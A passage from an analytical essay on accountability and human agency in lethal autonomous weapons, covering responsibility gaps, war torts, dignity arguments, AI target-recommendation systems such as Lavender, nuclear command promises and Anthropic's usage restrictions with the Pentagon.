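4. So nobody is responsible for some of the deaths that such machines cause.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

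Sparrow bases premise 5 on respect for the people killed, whose relatives he thinks are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. He allows for occasional accidents. Matthias stops at step 4. He thinks society cannot give up learning machines, so it will have to change its moral practice and laws.

### The operator

To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove her state of mind. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that war crimes require a person to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Small differences in the facts can therefore determine whether the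 operator is guilty.

| What the operator knew | State of mind | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| She launched in order to hit an ambulance | Intent | Yes |
| The software nearly always took ambulances for lorries, and ambulances used that road all day | Awareness that it would happen | Yes |
| The software sometimes made this mistake, and she accepted the risk | Recklessness | Yes in the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal; doubtful under Article 30 |
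| She had not read the test report that described the mistake | Negligence | Generally no |
| She had read everything, and nothing pointed to the mistake | No fault | No |

The third row is doubtful because a reckless person accepts that something *may* happen, while Article 30 refers to a result that *will* occur.

An operator's place in the table depends partly on how well other people have tested the weapon. In the invented tractor example, a large search led to an average of 1.2 wrongful attacks. An officer who knows that figure and orders the search anyway is close to the second row. If nobody has measured the error rate, she knows only that all weapons make mistakes, which is hardly enough to convict her. Good testing can therefore narrow the gap, but this also gives an army that fears prosecutions a reason to test less thoroughly.

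The operator in the original story belongs in the last row. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) shows that this part of the law had changed little in the decade after Crootof wrote. A conviction still required intent, knowledge or recklessness, which remained hard to prove when a weapon behaved unpredictably.

An act that is not a war crime may still be an offence. American military law punishes deaths caused by culpable negligence, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. Crootof opposes a general rule of that kind, because fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would be a war criminal. Her objection is much weaker against ordinary courts martial, which can punish a careless officer for a lesser offence, although the operator here was not careless.

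### The commander

The commander gave the order, so a court would apply the same test to him and acquit him for the same reason. Command responsibility, which has roots in the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, is a separate basis for convicting superiors who fail to deal with their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under his effective control commit a crime because he did not control them properly. He must also have known of the crime, or should have known, and have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or bring the offenders to justice.

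*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, finds a problem with every element of command responsibility when the subordinate is a weapon. A weapon has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. The commander may not know what it is about to attack, cannot stop it if it acts too fast or loses contact, and cannot punish it.

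The first problem alone defeats the charge, however good the army's radio links are. States could write a new rule for weapons, and Heyns suggested in 2013 that they might need to. Crootof replies that such proposals amount to liability for criminal negligence. Command responsibility also seems the wrong doctrine for a munition, because a commander who launches one is not supervising somebody else's choices. The lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom she cites, considers the commander's responsibility closer to direct responsibility.

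The commander's legal position changes after the first ambulance is hit. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's error would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It probably should if they all run the same software, because the next one is likely to make the same mistake. A commander who then sends an identical munition to a place with ambulances moves up to the third row of the table. The law can therefore deal with the second death more easily than the first. Human Rights Watch calls the time before anyone is on notice an "accountability-free period".

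### The programmer and the manufacturer

A programmer who deliberately made the munition attack ambulances would be guilty of a war crime, but one who made an honest mistake would not. Modern weapons may contain millions of lines of code by many people, none of whom knows the whole program. Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to blame each other, which would make guilt hard to prove. Crootof answers that courts sort out such disputes all the time. She is right about proof, but in the ambulance case nobody had the state of mind that a war crime requires.

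Civil claims seem more promising because, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out, tort law does not require the mental element of a crime. Under American product liability law, the family could argue that the munition had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it did not work as designed. Courts will infer such a defect when a car's brakes fail, but they appear not to have applied the doctrine to software. Human Rights Watch adds that civilian deaths do not prove a malfunction, because IHL allows some incidental ones. That point is weaker here, since the munition targeted the ambulance directly.

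The family could also claim that the design was defective. Under one test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, but courts have found even cruise control too complicated for this test. Under another, courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits and against safer designs. The family would need expensive experts for this, and there may be no similar weapon to compare it with.

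Even with good evidence, plaintiffs suing a manufacturer would probably lose, because American law protects military contractors in two ways. A manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. It is also immune from claims that arise from combat. Courts used the second rule to protect the maker of the air-defence system on the *Vincennes*, the warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that "you don't really have liability in war".

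Human Rights Watch examined American law because it is unusually friendly to claimants, and reasoned that victims would do no better elsewhere. This is plausible, but other countries may protect contractors less.

### The state

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaks an international obligation, and it must make full reparation even if no individual is guilty. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon's actions belong to the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. Human Rights Watch, which rejects nearly every other way of assigning responsibility, concedes that assigning it to the state would be relatively easy.

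The case of Flight 655 shows that a state can compensate victims' families without anyone being found guilty. Contrary to Kahn and colleagues' account, Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter and that the crew fired despite data suggesting it was no threat. Punishing the crew would require knowing which account is right, but Iran could make its claim against the United States on either. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars. The United States never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled that the United States had to pay.

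In the ambulance case, the state could deny that it broke the law. If its officers took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake, they arguably complied with IHL. Crootof (2022), in a second article titled *War Torts*, observes that no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians it affects. A state can therefore be responsible even if all its officers are acquitted, but probably not if the strike is found to be lawful.

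International law also gives the family no individual remedy, so they depend on their own government to take up the claim. American courts would be of little help, because the US government allows some civil claims against itself, but not those over policy choices, combat or events in a foreign country. The families of Flight 655's passengers sued there and lost under the combat exception. Britain's Supreme Court has allowed the families of British soldiers killed in Iraq to sue, but said that the Ministry of Defence would remain immune for decisions made in the heat of battle.

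### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

Many people would say that the commander is responsible simply because he chose to use the weapon. This reply disputes premise 2, because the commander controlled whether, where and for how long the munition flew, even though nobody controlled its mistake. Schieman argues similarly in *The Soldier's Share* that the ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame when autonomous weapons kill wrongfully.

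Sparrow concedes much of this. If autonomy means only that a weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, he writes, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who accepted the risk remains responsible. The munition in the example is a weapon of that kind. His objection concerns machines that really choose their targets. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to control but too immature to be responsible themselves. The comparison partly works against him, because most people would blame an adult who sends children into battle, both for sending them and for much of what they do there.

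Still, the reply shows only that the commander is responsible for taking a small risk that looked reasonable at the time. He owes the family an explanation, and the army should expect him to change his procedures, but neither makes him a criminal. An army could go further and have a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the munition does, so that the family would know whom to ask. But accepting responsibility would not give that officer any more control, so under premise 1 it would be unjust to punish her.

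### Is the gap any wider than for other accidents?

Others reject premise 5. They accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but deny that this makes a weapon unacceptable. Matthias himself describes a NASA technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Crootof notes that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether someone can be held accountable for violations that follow from its use. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, goes further, arguing that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent presupposition and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

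Human Rights Watch sees an important difference between a robot and a soldier. If a soldier commits a crime, a court can convict him even if his commander knew nothing, whereas with a robot, a court may be unable to convict anyone. This difference applies to crimes, but the strike on the ambulance was a mistake. A soldier who looked through binoculars and honestly mistook the muddy ambulance for a lorry would not be a war criminal either. The responsibility gap for honest mistakes is therefore about as wide without autonomous weapons.

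The responsibility gap is wider where a machine fails to notice something a human would have noticed. A soldier who sees a white flag and fires anyway is guilty of a crime, but a munition that cannot recognise the flag may kill the same people because of a technical limitation. Sparrow's example needs a machine with its own reasons for killing prisoners, but a very simple weapon can produce the same result without any. The best candidate for responsibility is then whoever sent such a weapon to a place where people might surrender.

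A few writers dispute premise 3 instead. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the idea that a machine cannot properly be punished, and the lawyer Gabriel Hallevy has argued that courts could punish robots much as they punish corporations. Sparrow replies that a machine can be punished only if its suffering would move people as human suffering does. No weapon in service is close to meeting that condition, and the munition in the example could not be punished anyway because it destroyed itself in the strike.

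### War torts

Crootof accepts that criminal law leaves a gap but thinks courts should not fill it by convicting people who did not act wilfully. She proposes a category of *war torts*, serious violations of IHL for which a state must pay whether or not anyone has committed a war crime. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek a remedy. For autonomous weapons she wants strict liability, under which the state pays for the harm even if everyone was careful.

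Strict liability gives a state a financial reason to use the weapon less often, as well as more carefully. Under a negligence rule, a careful army pays nothing whether it launches one munition or thirty, and the victims bear the cost of accidents that are no one's fault. In the earlier invented example, each small search led to 0.04 wrongful attacks on average. If the state owed 500,000 dollars for each wrongful attack, the expected cost would be 20,000 dollars for one search and 600,000 for thirty. An army might well find that cheap, so the deterrent effect depends on the amount owed per attack.

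Crootof thinks governments might agree, because they could accept responsibility without accepting moral blame. The United States offered to compensate the families of Flight 655's victims shortly after the disaster, while Iran was still calling it a crime. Between 2001 and spring 2007, it also paid about 32 million dollars to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq. But such payments may suit governments because they are voluntary, and a government willing to make them may still refuse to be obliged to pay. Crootof's 2022 article also addresses lawful but unintended harm, which would include the strike on the ambulance even if it broke no rule. States would probably find responsibility for such harm harder to accept.

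Human Rights Watch rejects no-fault compensation as a substitute for personal accountability because it wants the law to deter future crimes and give victims recognition that somebody wronged them. It also doubts that many governments would agree to pay. It proposes banning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The case for recognition is strong where someone has done wrong, but retribution requires a guilty person, and there is none in the ambulance case. A better version of the argument is that states should not adopt weapons that regularly cause deaths for which nobody is guilty. The strength of that version depends on how often the weapons cause such deaths. Human Rights Watch's argument also covers fewer weapons than the GGE's description, because it excludes systems whose operators can review and veto each strike.

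### The moral crumple zone

An army that wants to avoid a responsibility gap can put a person next to the machine and make that person answer for what it does. The researcher M. C. Elish called the result a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it.

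Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. According to Crootof's summary, the stall alarm went silent when the stall went beyond the system's limits. Each time the pilot began to correct the stall, the alarm sounded again, which suggested that he was doing the wrong thing. The alarm's designers had far more time to think about it than the pilot did, but it is easy to call the crash pilot error because he was the last person who could have saved the aircraft.

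Suppose the munition's operator now has a screen and a button that cancels the attack. The screen shows a blurred vehicle labelled "army lorry", and she has eight seconds to decide. If she does nothing, an inquiry can say she failed to intervene, although she had little reason to doubt the label. If Hawley's account is right, the battalion officer in the F-18 case was similarly blamed for not aborting a missile he never meant to launch.

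The gap and the crumple zone are opposite failures, and fixing one can cause the other. Sparrow recognised this in 2007, when he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer held responsible for them. The rule that responsibility should not exceed ability reduces this danger. So does the tracing condition, under which responsibility in the example may extend beyond the operator to the official who approved a display that did not warn of doubtful matches.

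### What does "cannot be transferred to machines" settle?

The guiding principles of 2019 and the later drafts of the rolling text stated that accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE's March session, welcomed this wording but argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama said in September that human control is needed to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation.

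Under this sentence, the state and its officers cannot blame the software for the strike on the ambulance, but it does not specify who must answer for it. If it means that some individual is always guilty, it is false, since every officer in the example could be innocent. A more plausible reading is that states and people keep their duties when they use a machine. In the example, they may all have fulfilled those duties even though the strike killed the patients.

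Human control does not fully solve this problem either. Crootof points out that a well-tested weapon may commit a serious violation even when its operator made an informed decision. Investigators would know who was in control, but a court could not convict her. Control does make it easier to find out who decided what, and so to detect recklessness.

The British delegation told the GGE in September that focusing too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life could miss other important controls. A wider focus helps protect operators from becoming a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, because it also considers the role of designers and procurement officials. But it makes it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else. A state could prevent that by recording, before a munition enters service, who approved its known error rate and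 which ministry will pay compensation if it mistakenly hits something like an ambulance.

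## Why might human agency matter even if a machine made fewer mistakes?

Suppose a state kept such records, paid for every mistaken strike, and had software that confused ambulances with lorries less often than soldiers do. Some people would still object to letting the munition select whom to kill. Their objection is clearest when no mistake occurs. Suppose an enemy soldier walks to a stream to fetch water, in a valley with no civilians, and a munition built to hunt soldiers correctly identifies and kills him. He was a lawful target, so there is no crime and nobody to blame.

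A sniper could also have lawfully killed the man, but she would have seen him with his bucket and might have let him go. The munition's user did not know he was there, and its software could not reconsider. According to the argument from agency, such a killing is wrong in itself, because a decision to kill must come from someone who can deliberate, hesitate and refrain.

### How the ICRC brought agency into the talks

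In August 2017 the ICRC invited independent experts, including Robert Sparrow and Mary Wareham, to a two-day meeting on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* followed in April 2018, and the participants did not necessarily share its conclusions.

The report argues that responsibility and dignity depend on human agency. People who use force must be able to justify it morally, not just explain what caused it, and they can hardly justify an attack that they did not specifically intend. Dignity is at stake because it matters how people die as well as whether they do. The ICRC reports that many think letting a machine in effect make the decision undermines the dignity of even lawful targets.

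The user gives the weapon a general instruction (a description, an area and a period) instead of choosing a particular vehicle on a particular street corner, so it is doubtful that she intends any specific attack. The ICRC therefore thinks it is not enough that people "developed, deployed and activated" the weapon.

More than 30 states, including France, Germany and India, had already raised ethical concerns at CCW meetings. But the GGE's 2017 report listed control, judgement, involvement and supervision as concepts for the human role, and not agency. The ICRC used agency to explain the purpose of the other terms. It held that states needed enough control to preserve human agency and moral responsibility, whether they called that control "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". This gave delegates a reason to demand control even where the law did not require it. However, "agency" never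 replaced "control" or "judgement" in the main formulas, and the elements adopted in September 2026 no longer mention ethical considerations.

### A duty not to delegate killing

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, published six years before the ICRC's report, Asaro (2012) argued from the same concern for a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate.

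One of his reasons comes from how armies delegate authority. A general can pass authority down to a private because the private takes on the responsibility that goes with it. A machine cannot take on responsibility, so nobody can give it authority.

Another reason is that applying the law requires interpretation. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, to count as direct participation, an act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to support one side against the other. A man firing a rifle from a farmhouse may be an insurgent, or he may be defending his family against looters. To tell the difference, someone has to understand why he is shooting.

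Asaro also compares killing in war with a court's judgement. He argues that due process is the right to have people consider whether a rule fits the case, and that no machine could replace this, however well it performed. The comparison suits the man in the farmhouse, whose status is in doubt, but it suits the soldier at the stream much less well because the law lets his enemies kill him without a hearing.

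### Dignity

In the soldier's case, the argument for human agency has to appeal to something like dignity. Heyns told the CCW meeting in April 2016 that machines would reduce people to objects: "They become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". He objected that a weapon programmed in advance cannot consider whether there is another way out. Heyns (2017) connected autonomous weapons with the right to a dignified life. He accepted that people remain in the wider decision-making loop, so his concern is who finally determines whom to attack and when.

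The reasoning seems to be that killing someone denies his worth unless the killer treats his life as a reason not to kill him. Software can classify a man fetching water from a stream, but it does not recognise him as somebody whose death matters. The person using the weapon cannot do this for it, because she does not know who will come for water.

The Holy See, which takes part in the CCW as a state, has long made this argument. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic warned UN experts that robotic weapons would make war "more detached from human agency", according to Glatz's *Vatican official*. Archbishop Balestrero, who later represented the Holy See in Geneva, distinguished a choice from a decision, which also requires someone to consider values and duties, according to the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Holy See*. In its August 2024 statement to the GGE, the Holy See (2024) quoted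 Pope Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

In his first encyclical, in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that lethal decisions "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes" (quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). In November the Holy See gave the Review Conference a position paper, which RIIAL's *Santa Sede* summarises. The Holy See argues there that obeying international humanitarian law is indispensable but insufficient, because compliance does not settle whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. It appeals to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people in cases no treaty covers, through the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether this clause can make a weapon unlawful or is only an ethical guide.

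The paper argues that moral judgement "involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people", in the English version quoted by Payne in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*. Someone who isn't religious can agree, provided they believe that recognising a person matters even when that person dies anyway.

The argument also counts against sham human decisions. According to the Holy See's paper, nominal supervision is not real control if an operation moves too fast for anyone to question a recommendation and refuse it.

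### Arkin's case for the machine

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could obey the law better than soldiers do. As Asaro summarises the proposal, engineers would translate IHL, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints, and an "ethical governor" would block any action that broke them. A robot can wait to identify a shadow that a frightened soldier might fire at, because the army can accept losing the robot. If Arkin is right, insisting on human decisions will lead to more deaths, including those of civilians the law is supposed to protect.

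Asaro replies that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, so armies can reduce fear and stress without handing the decision to a machine. Asaro also argues that if software can distinguish civilians from combatants better than people can, it can advise the people making the decision. This second reply is weaker than it seems because a person who overrules a very accurate system too often will make the results worse.

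It might be better to have a soldier decide when to attack and use software that could block her attack but not start one. Arkin's governor already works by blocking attacks, so it would fit this role. The army would avoid many wrongful attacks without delegating any decision to attack. It would also miss some lawful attacks because no person ordered them in time, which is a serious drawback when the enemy is shooting back.

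Arkin's claim is also a prediction, and the ICRC noted in 2018 that claims of lower risk to civilians remained contentious without supporting evidence. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects that the moral case for these weapons too often relies on an idealised picture of them. It argues that they dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because killing becomes routine and moral restraint wears away. An army like that might kill more often, which would not show up in a count of errors per strike. But this too is a prediction that evidence could refute, whereas the argument from agency is supposed to hold even if Arkin's robots perform exactly as promised.

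### Shells and mines

An artillery shell does not deliberate either, and a gunner ten kilometres away never sees the men in the trench she is firing at. If that does not violate their dignity, it is hard to see why the autonomous munition violates the dignity of the man at the stream.

The usual answer is that the gunner deliberates, even though the shell does not. She decides to attack that trench now, and she can hold fire if she hears that the men have surrendered. Nobody makes a similar decision about the man at the stream. This answer works only if the argument rests on a fairly modest requirement, that someone decides to attack these people, here and now, without necessarily considering each of them as an individual.

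Even so, the difference can be very small. An officer who shells a wood because enemy troops are probably in it knows little more about her victims than one who sends a munition to search the same wood for ten minutes. The ICRC reports the view that there may be no clear point at which agency is lost. I do not think anyone has fully answered this.

Mines are less of a problem for the argument, although nobody decides who will step on one. The ICRC accepts the comparison and quotes a US Defense Department manual that calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on grounds of agency can oppose anti-personnel mines as well. The Holy See (2025) did so at the UN, extending its concern about mines to every weapon that operates without meaningful human control. But states banned these mines largely because they harmed civilians, so the ban is poor evidence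 that states accept the argument about dignity.

### Is dignity too vague?

Amanda Sharkey (2018) distinguishes objections to autonomous weapons based on whether machines can follow IHL, on human judgement and dignity, and on global stability and the likelihood of war. She thinks it unwise to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also offend against it.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that some may find the concept of dignity distinctly Western and individualistic. It notes that China's submissions to the GGE contained essentially every objection in the ICRC's report except the one based on dignity. It also says that violations of dignity will often be invisible.

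The cultural point seems overstated. The ICRC lists Algeria, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Zambia among the states that have raised ethical concerns, and Buddhist and Muslim groups joined Christian ones in a 2023 statement against autonomous weapons. A crater does not show whether a person chose the target, which makes enforcement difficult but does not make the act any less wrong.

The more serious objection to the dignity principle is that it is vague. A treaty could avoid this by leaving out the word "dignity" and requiring that a person who is able to refrain decides on each attack. That rule is clear enough to apply, but its justification would probably still rest on respect for persons, so the philosophical problem remains. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* emphasises one practical advantage of the principle, which is that engineers cannot satisfy it with better software, as they might if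 the only worry were that machines confuse civilians with soldiers.

### Two weapons

Imagine a campaign against enemy infantry. With weapon A, a trained soldier who has enough time decides on each target, and 20 civilians die. Weapon B chooses its own targets, and 10 civilians die. The military result is the same, and the state takes the same responsibility and pays the same compensation per victim. The table shows which weapon three different views favour, and what happens if the example changes.

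| Civilian deaths and circumstances | Only results matter | Nobody may ever delegate killing | Agency matters, but so do lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20, B: 10 | B | A | Depends on how much agency is worth |
| A: 20, B: 19 | B | A | Probably A |
| A: 20, B: 1 | B | A | Probably B |
| A: 20, B: 10, but A's operator approves everything | B | Neither | B |
| A: 20, B: 10, and the targets are missiles with nobody on board | B | Possibly B | B |

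People who care only about results must choose the machine even if it saves just one more life than a human would, and they must also say that nothing of value is lost when nobody decides whom to kill.

Strict opponents of delegation must accept a harder conclusion, because they have to choose A even though ten more civilians die, and explain that choice to the ten families. The indignity they want to prevent would mainly affect enemy soldiers, but the additional people killed are civilians, who would presumably have preferred B. The principle that we may not kill one innocent person to save five does not help these opponents, because the army kills civilians with either weapon.

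Asaro would look for a third weapon that combines A's human decisions with B's software. It would kill perhaps 12 civilians. An army should certainly try to build it, but anyone who holds the strict view still has to justify the two extra deaths.

The view in the last column seems intuitively the most defensible to many people, though it gives no way to work out how many lives agency is worth. A 2017 survey by Ilse Verdiesen, which the ICRC cites, suggests that people care about more than results. Respondents compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences, and one of their main objections to the autonomous weapons was a lack of respect for human dignity. Yet the Dutch defence ministry staff in the survey considered the two equally fair. Surveys like this show that the intuition is common, but it could still be wrong.

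### Why the argument leads to a ban on targeting people

Under a general standard of control, people must be able to foresee and limit what a weapon does. Suppose only enemy soldiers can enter a fenced strip of land, and a commander lets a munition find and attack them there for ten minutes. She might meet that standard, since anyone the munition kills will be a soldier. Under the argument from agency, the killing is still objectionable because nobody decided to kill that particular man. A smaller area or a shorter time would make mistakes rarer, but still nobody would decide whom to kill. If a person chose each target, the weapon would no longer be autonomous. So the argument rules out autonomous weapons that target people, however well their users limit them. It gives little reason to oppose a weapon that shoots down missiles, for which ordinary limits and supervision may be enough.

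In 2018 the ICRC said only that its ethical concerns might "perhaps" preclude anti-personnel systems. By 2021 it recommended a ban, and in August 2026 it proposed to prohibit developing or using any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is close to the US manual's description of mines. The proposed ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way.

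You can support this ban without accepting the argument about dignity. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing people who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police would use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog, warns that the people most exposed to such weapons will be those with the least power to make them or to defend themselves. Software that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the worry about killing people who surrender, but not the objection from agency. Even someone who would accept less human agency in exchange for fewer mistakes can support the ban as long as nobody has shown that a weapon like B exists.

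The boundary between people and objects does not quite fit the argument, because when a munition picks out a tank, nobody has decided to kill the three soldiers inside. They could in principle climb out and get away, but they may get no warning. The Holy See's November paper goes further than the ICRC and proposes also banning systems that can be expected to cause incidental casualties. That could rule out many munitions that seek out vehicles, so armies that depend on them are unlikely to agree. The ICRC's boundary is less consistent, but a government can check whether a weapon complies before buying it by looking at which target profiles its software contains.

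## Do the same demands apply to other military uses of AI?

A ban on target profiles that represent people would not cover software that draws up a list of people and leaves an officer to approve each name. Such software is not an autonomous weapon under the GGE's description, because a person formally selects the target. But if the officer approves every name without really checking, a man on the list is hardly better off than the soldier at the stream.

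### Software that proposes targets

A typical system of this kind collects data such as intercepted calls, phone locations and aerial images. It compares people or buildings with known fighters or military sites and gives each person or building a score. Officers choose a cut-off, and everything above it goes on a list. An analyst checks each entry, someone estimates the civilian harm, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

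The cut-off score for the list matters as much as the approvals. Lowering it adds weaker matches, and an officer who sees one name at a time may not know that it has been lowered. Her review also adds little if she checks a score against the same intercepts that produced it. The Tornado's missing IFF reply posed the same problem.

Israel's army has acknowledged using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to recommend targets in Gaza. Much of the public evidence on how officers handled such recommendations comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers in April 2024. They described another system, Lavender, that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups and at one point had marked some 37,000 people. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although a check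 of a sample had found about one in ten wrongly marked.

The army denied using AI to identify fighters or predict whether someone was a fighter. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides accept that the software existed and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much those people checked before approving them.

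By the officers' figures, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking that a target is male would catch very few of them. By the army's account, a quick approval might be adequate because an analyst had already done the main checking. The officers said that nobody required them to look at the underlying intelligence. The officers were anonymous and the army was defending itself, so the army's records would be better evidence than either account.

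Less is known about the 2026 war with Iran. The US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" and said that humans make the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. One of the tools was Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon used it to support operations in the war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither account gives a review time, and the claim that humans make the final calls would be true whether an officer spent 20 seconds or an hour on a name.

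Most of the GGE's measures fit these systems poorly. Limiting the area or duration of an attack does not improve a list that an officer approves name by name. More useful limits would cover how many names one officer may approve in an hour, who may lower the cut-off, and how often reviewers can reject proposals before someone must investigate the software.

### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments had been cautious about similar language for conventional weapons. China found the GGE's proposed limits on area and duration too restrictive, and the United States denied that control was a legal standard.

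The nuclear promise is easier to make because a state that keeps people in charge of its nuclear launches gives up no weapon and probably loses no battle. No leader wants to hand this decision to a machine, or even to a general. A nuclear launch is also a single decision at the top of government, while an air-defence crew may face 20 missiles at once. Each side benefits if the other keeps the same promise, since a mistaken launch by either could destroy both.

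The promise made in Lima is also narrower than the 2022 commitment by France, Britain and the United States to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the 2022 commitment to the systems that warn a president of an attack.

Human judgment can matter before the final decision to launch a weapon, as it did in the case of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 his screens showed five American missiles, and he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles, so a rule that covers only the final decision would allow software to replace him. A leader could then be in full control of a decision based on a false warning.

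The General Assembly addressed these earlier stages in late 2025 by adopting a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. Governments that promise human control in their own words may still object when other states define what it requires.

### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also made non-binding promises about military AI in general, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which are separate from the declaration and have their own texts.

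| Text | Support | The human role |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | People remain responsible and accountable for decisions |
| Political Declaration, revised in November 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain and Israel, but not China or Russia | Personnel exercise "appropriate care"; a responsible human chain of command |
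| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgement and control over force |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons; clear chains of command |

The declaration became weaker on the human role before most states joined it. The February version called for appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", and included a paragraph on human control over nuclear weapons. The November version dropped the phrase on human judgment and the nuclear paragraph. These cuts may have made the declaration easier to sign, but a government can now endorse it without promising that a person will make any particular judgment. The American proposal of "judgement and care"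 at the GGE in March 2026 was therefore a little stronger than the declaration.

These texts have some practical content. The declaration asks states to train personnel, test systems, and be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. An army that did all this would probably make fewer mistakes with a target list. But nobody checks whether signatories comply, and support for the REAIM texts fell in 2026, as armies were using more of the technology.

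### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can try to limit military uses of its AI through its terms of sale. US defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two.

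Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that proper guardrails do not yet exist. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and said that the department had declined an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. Better software could therefore answer his objection to autonomous weapons. Unlike the ICRC and the Holy See, he did not argue that a person must always decide whom to kill. His objection to mass surveillance was more a matter of principle, since he called it incompatible with democratic values.

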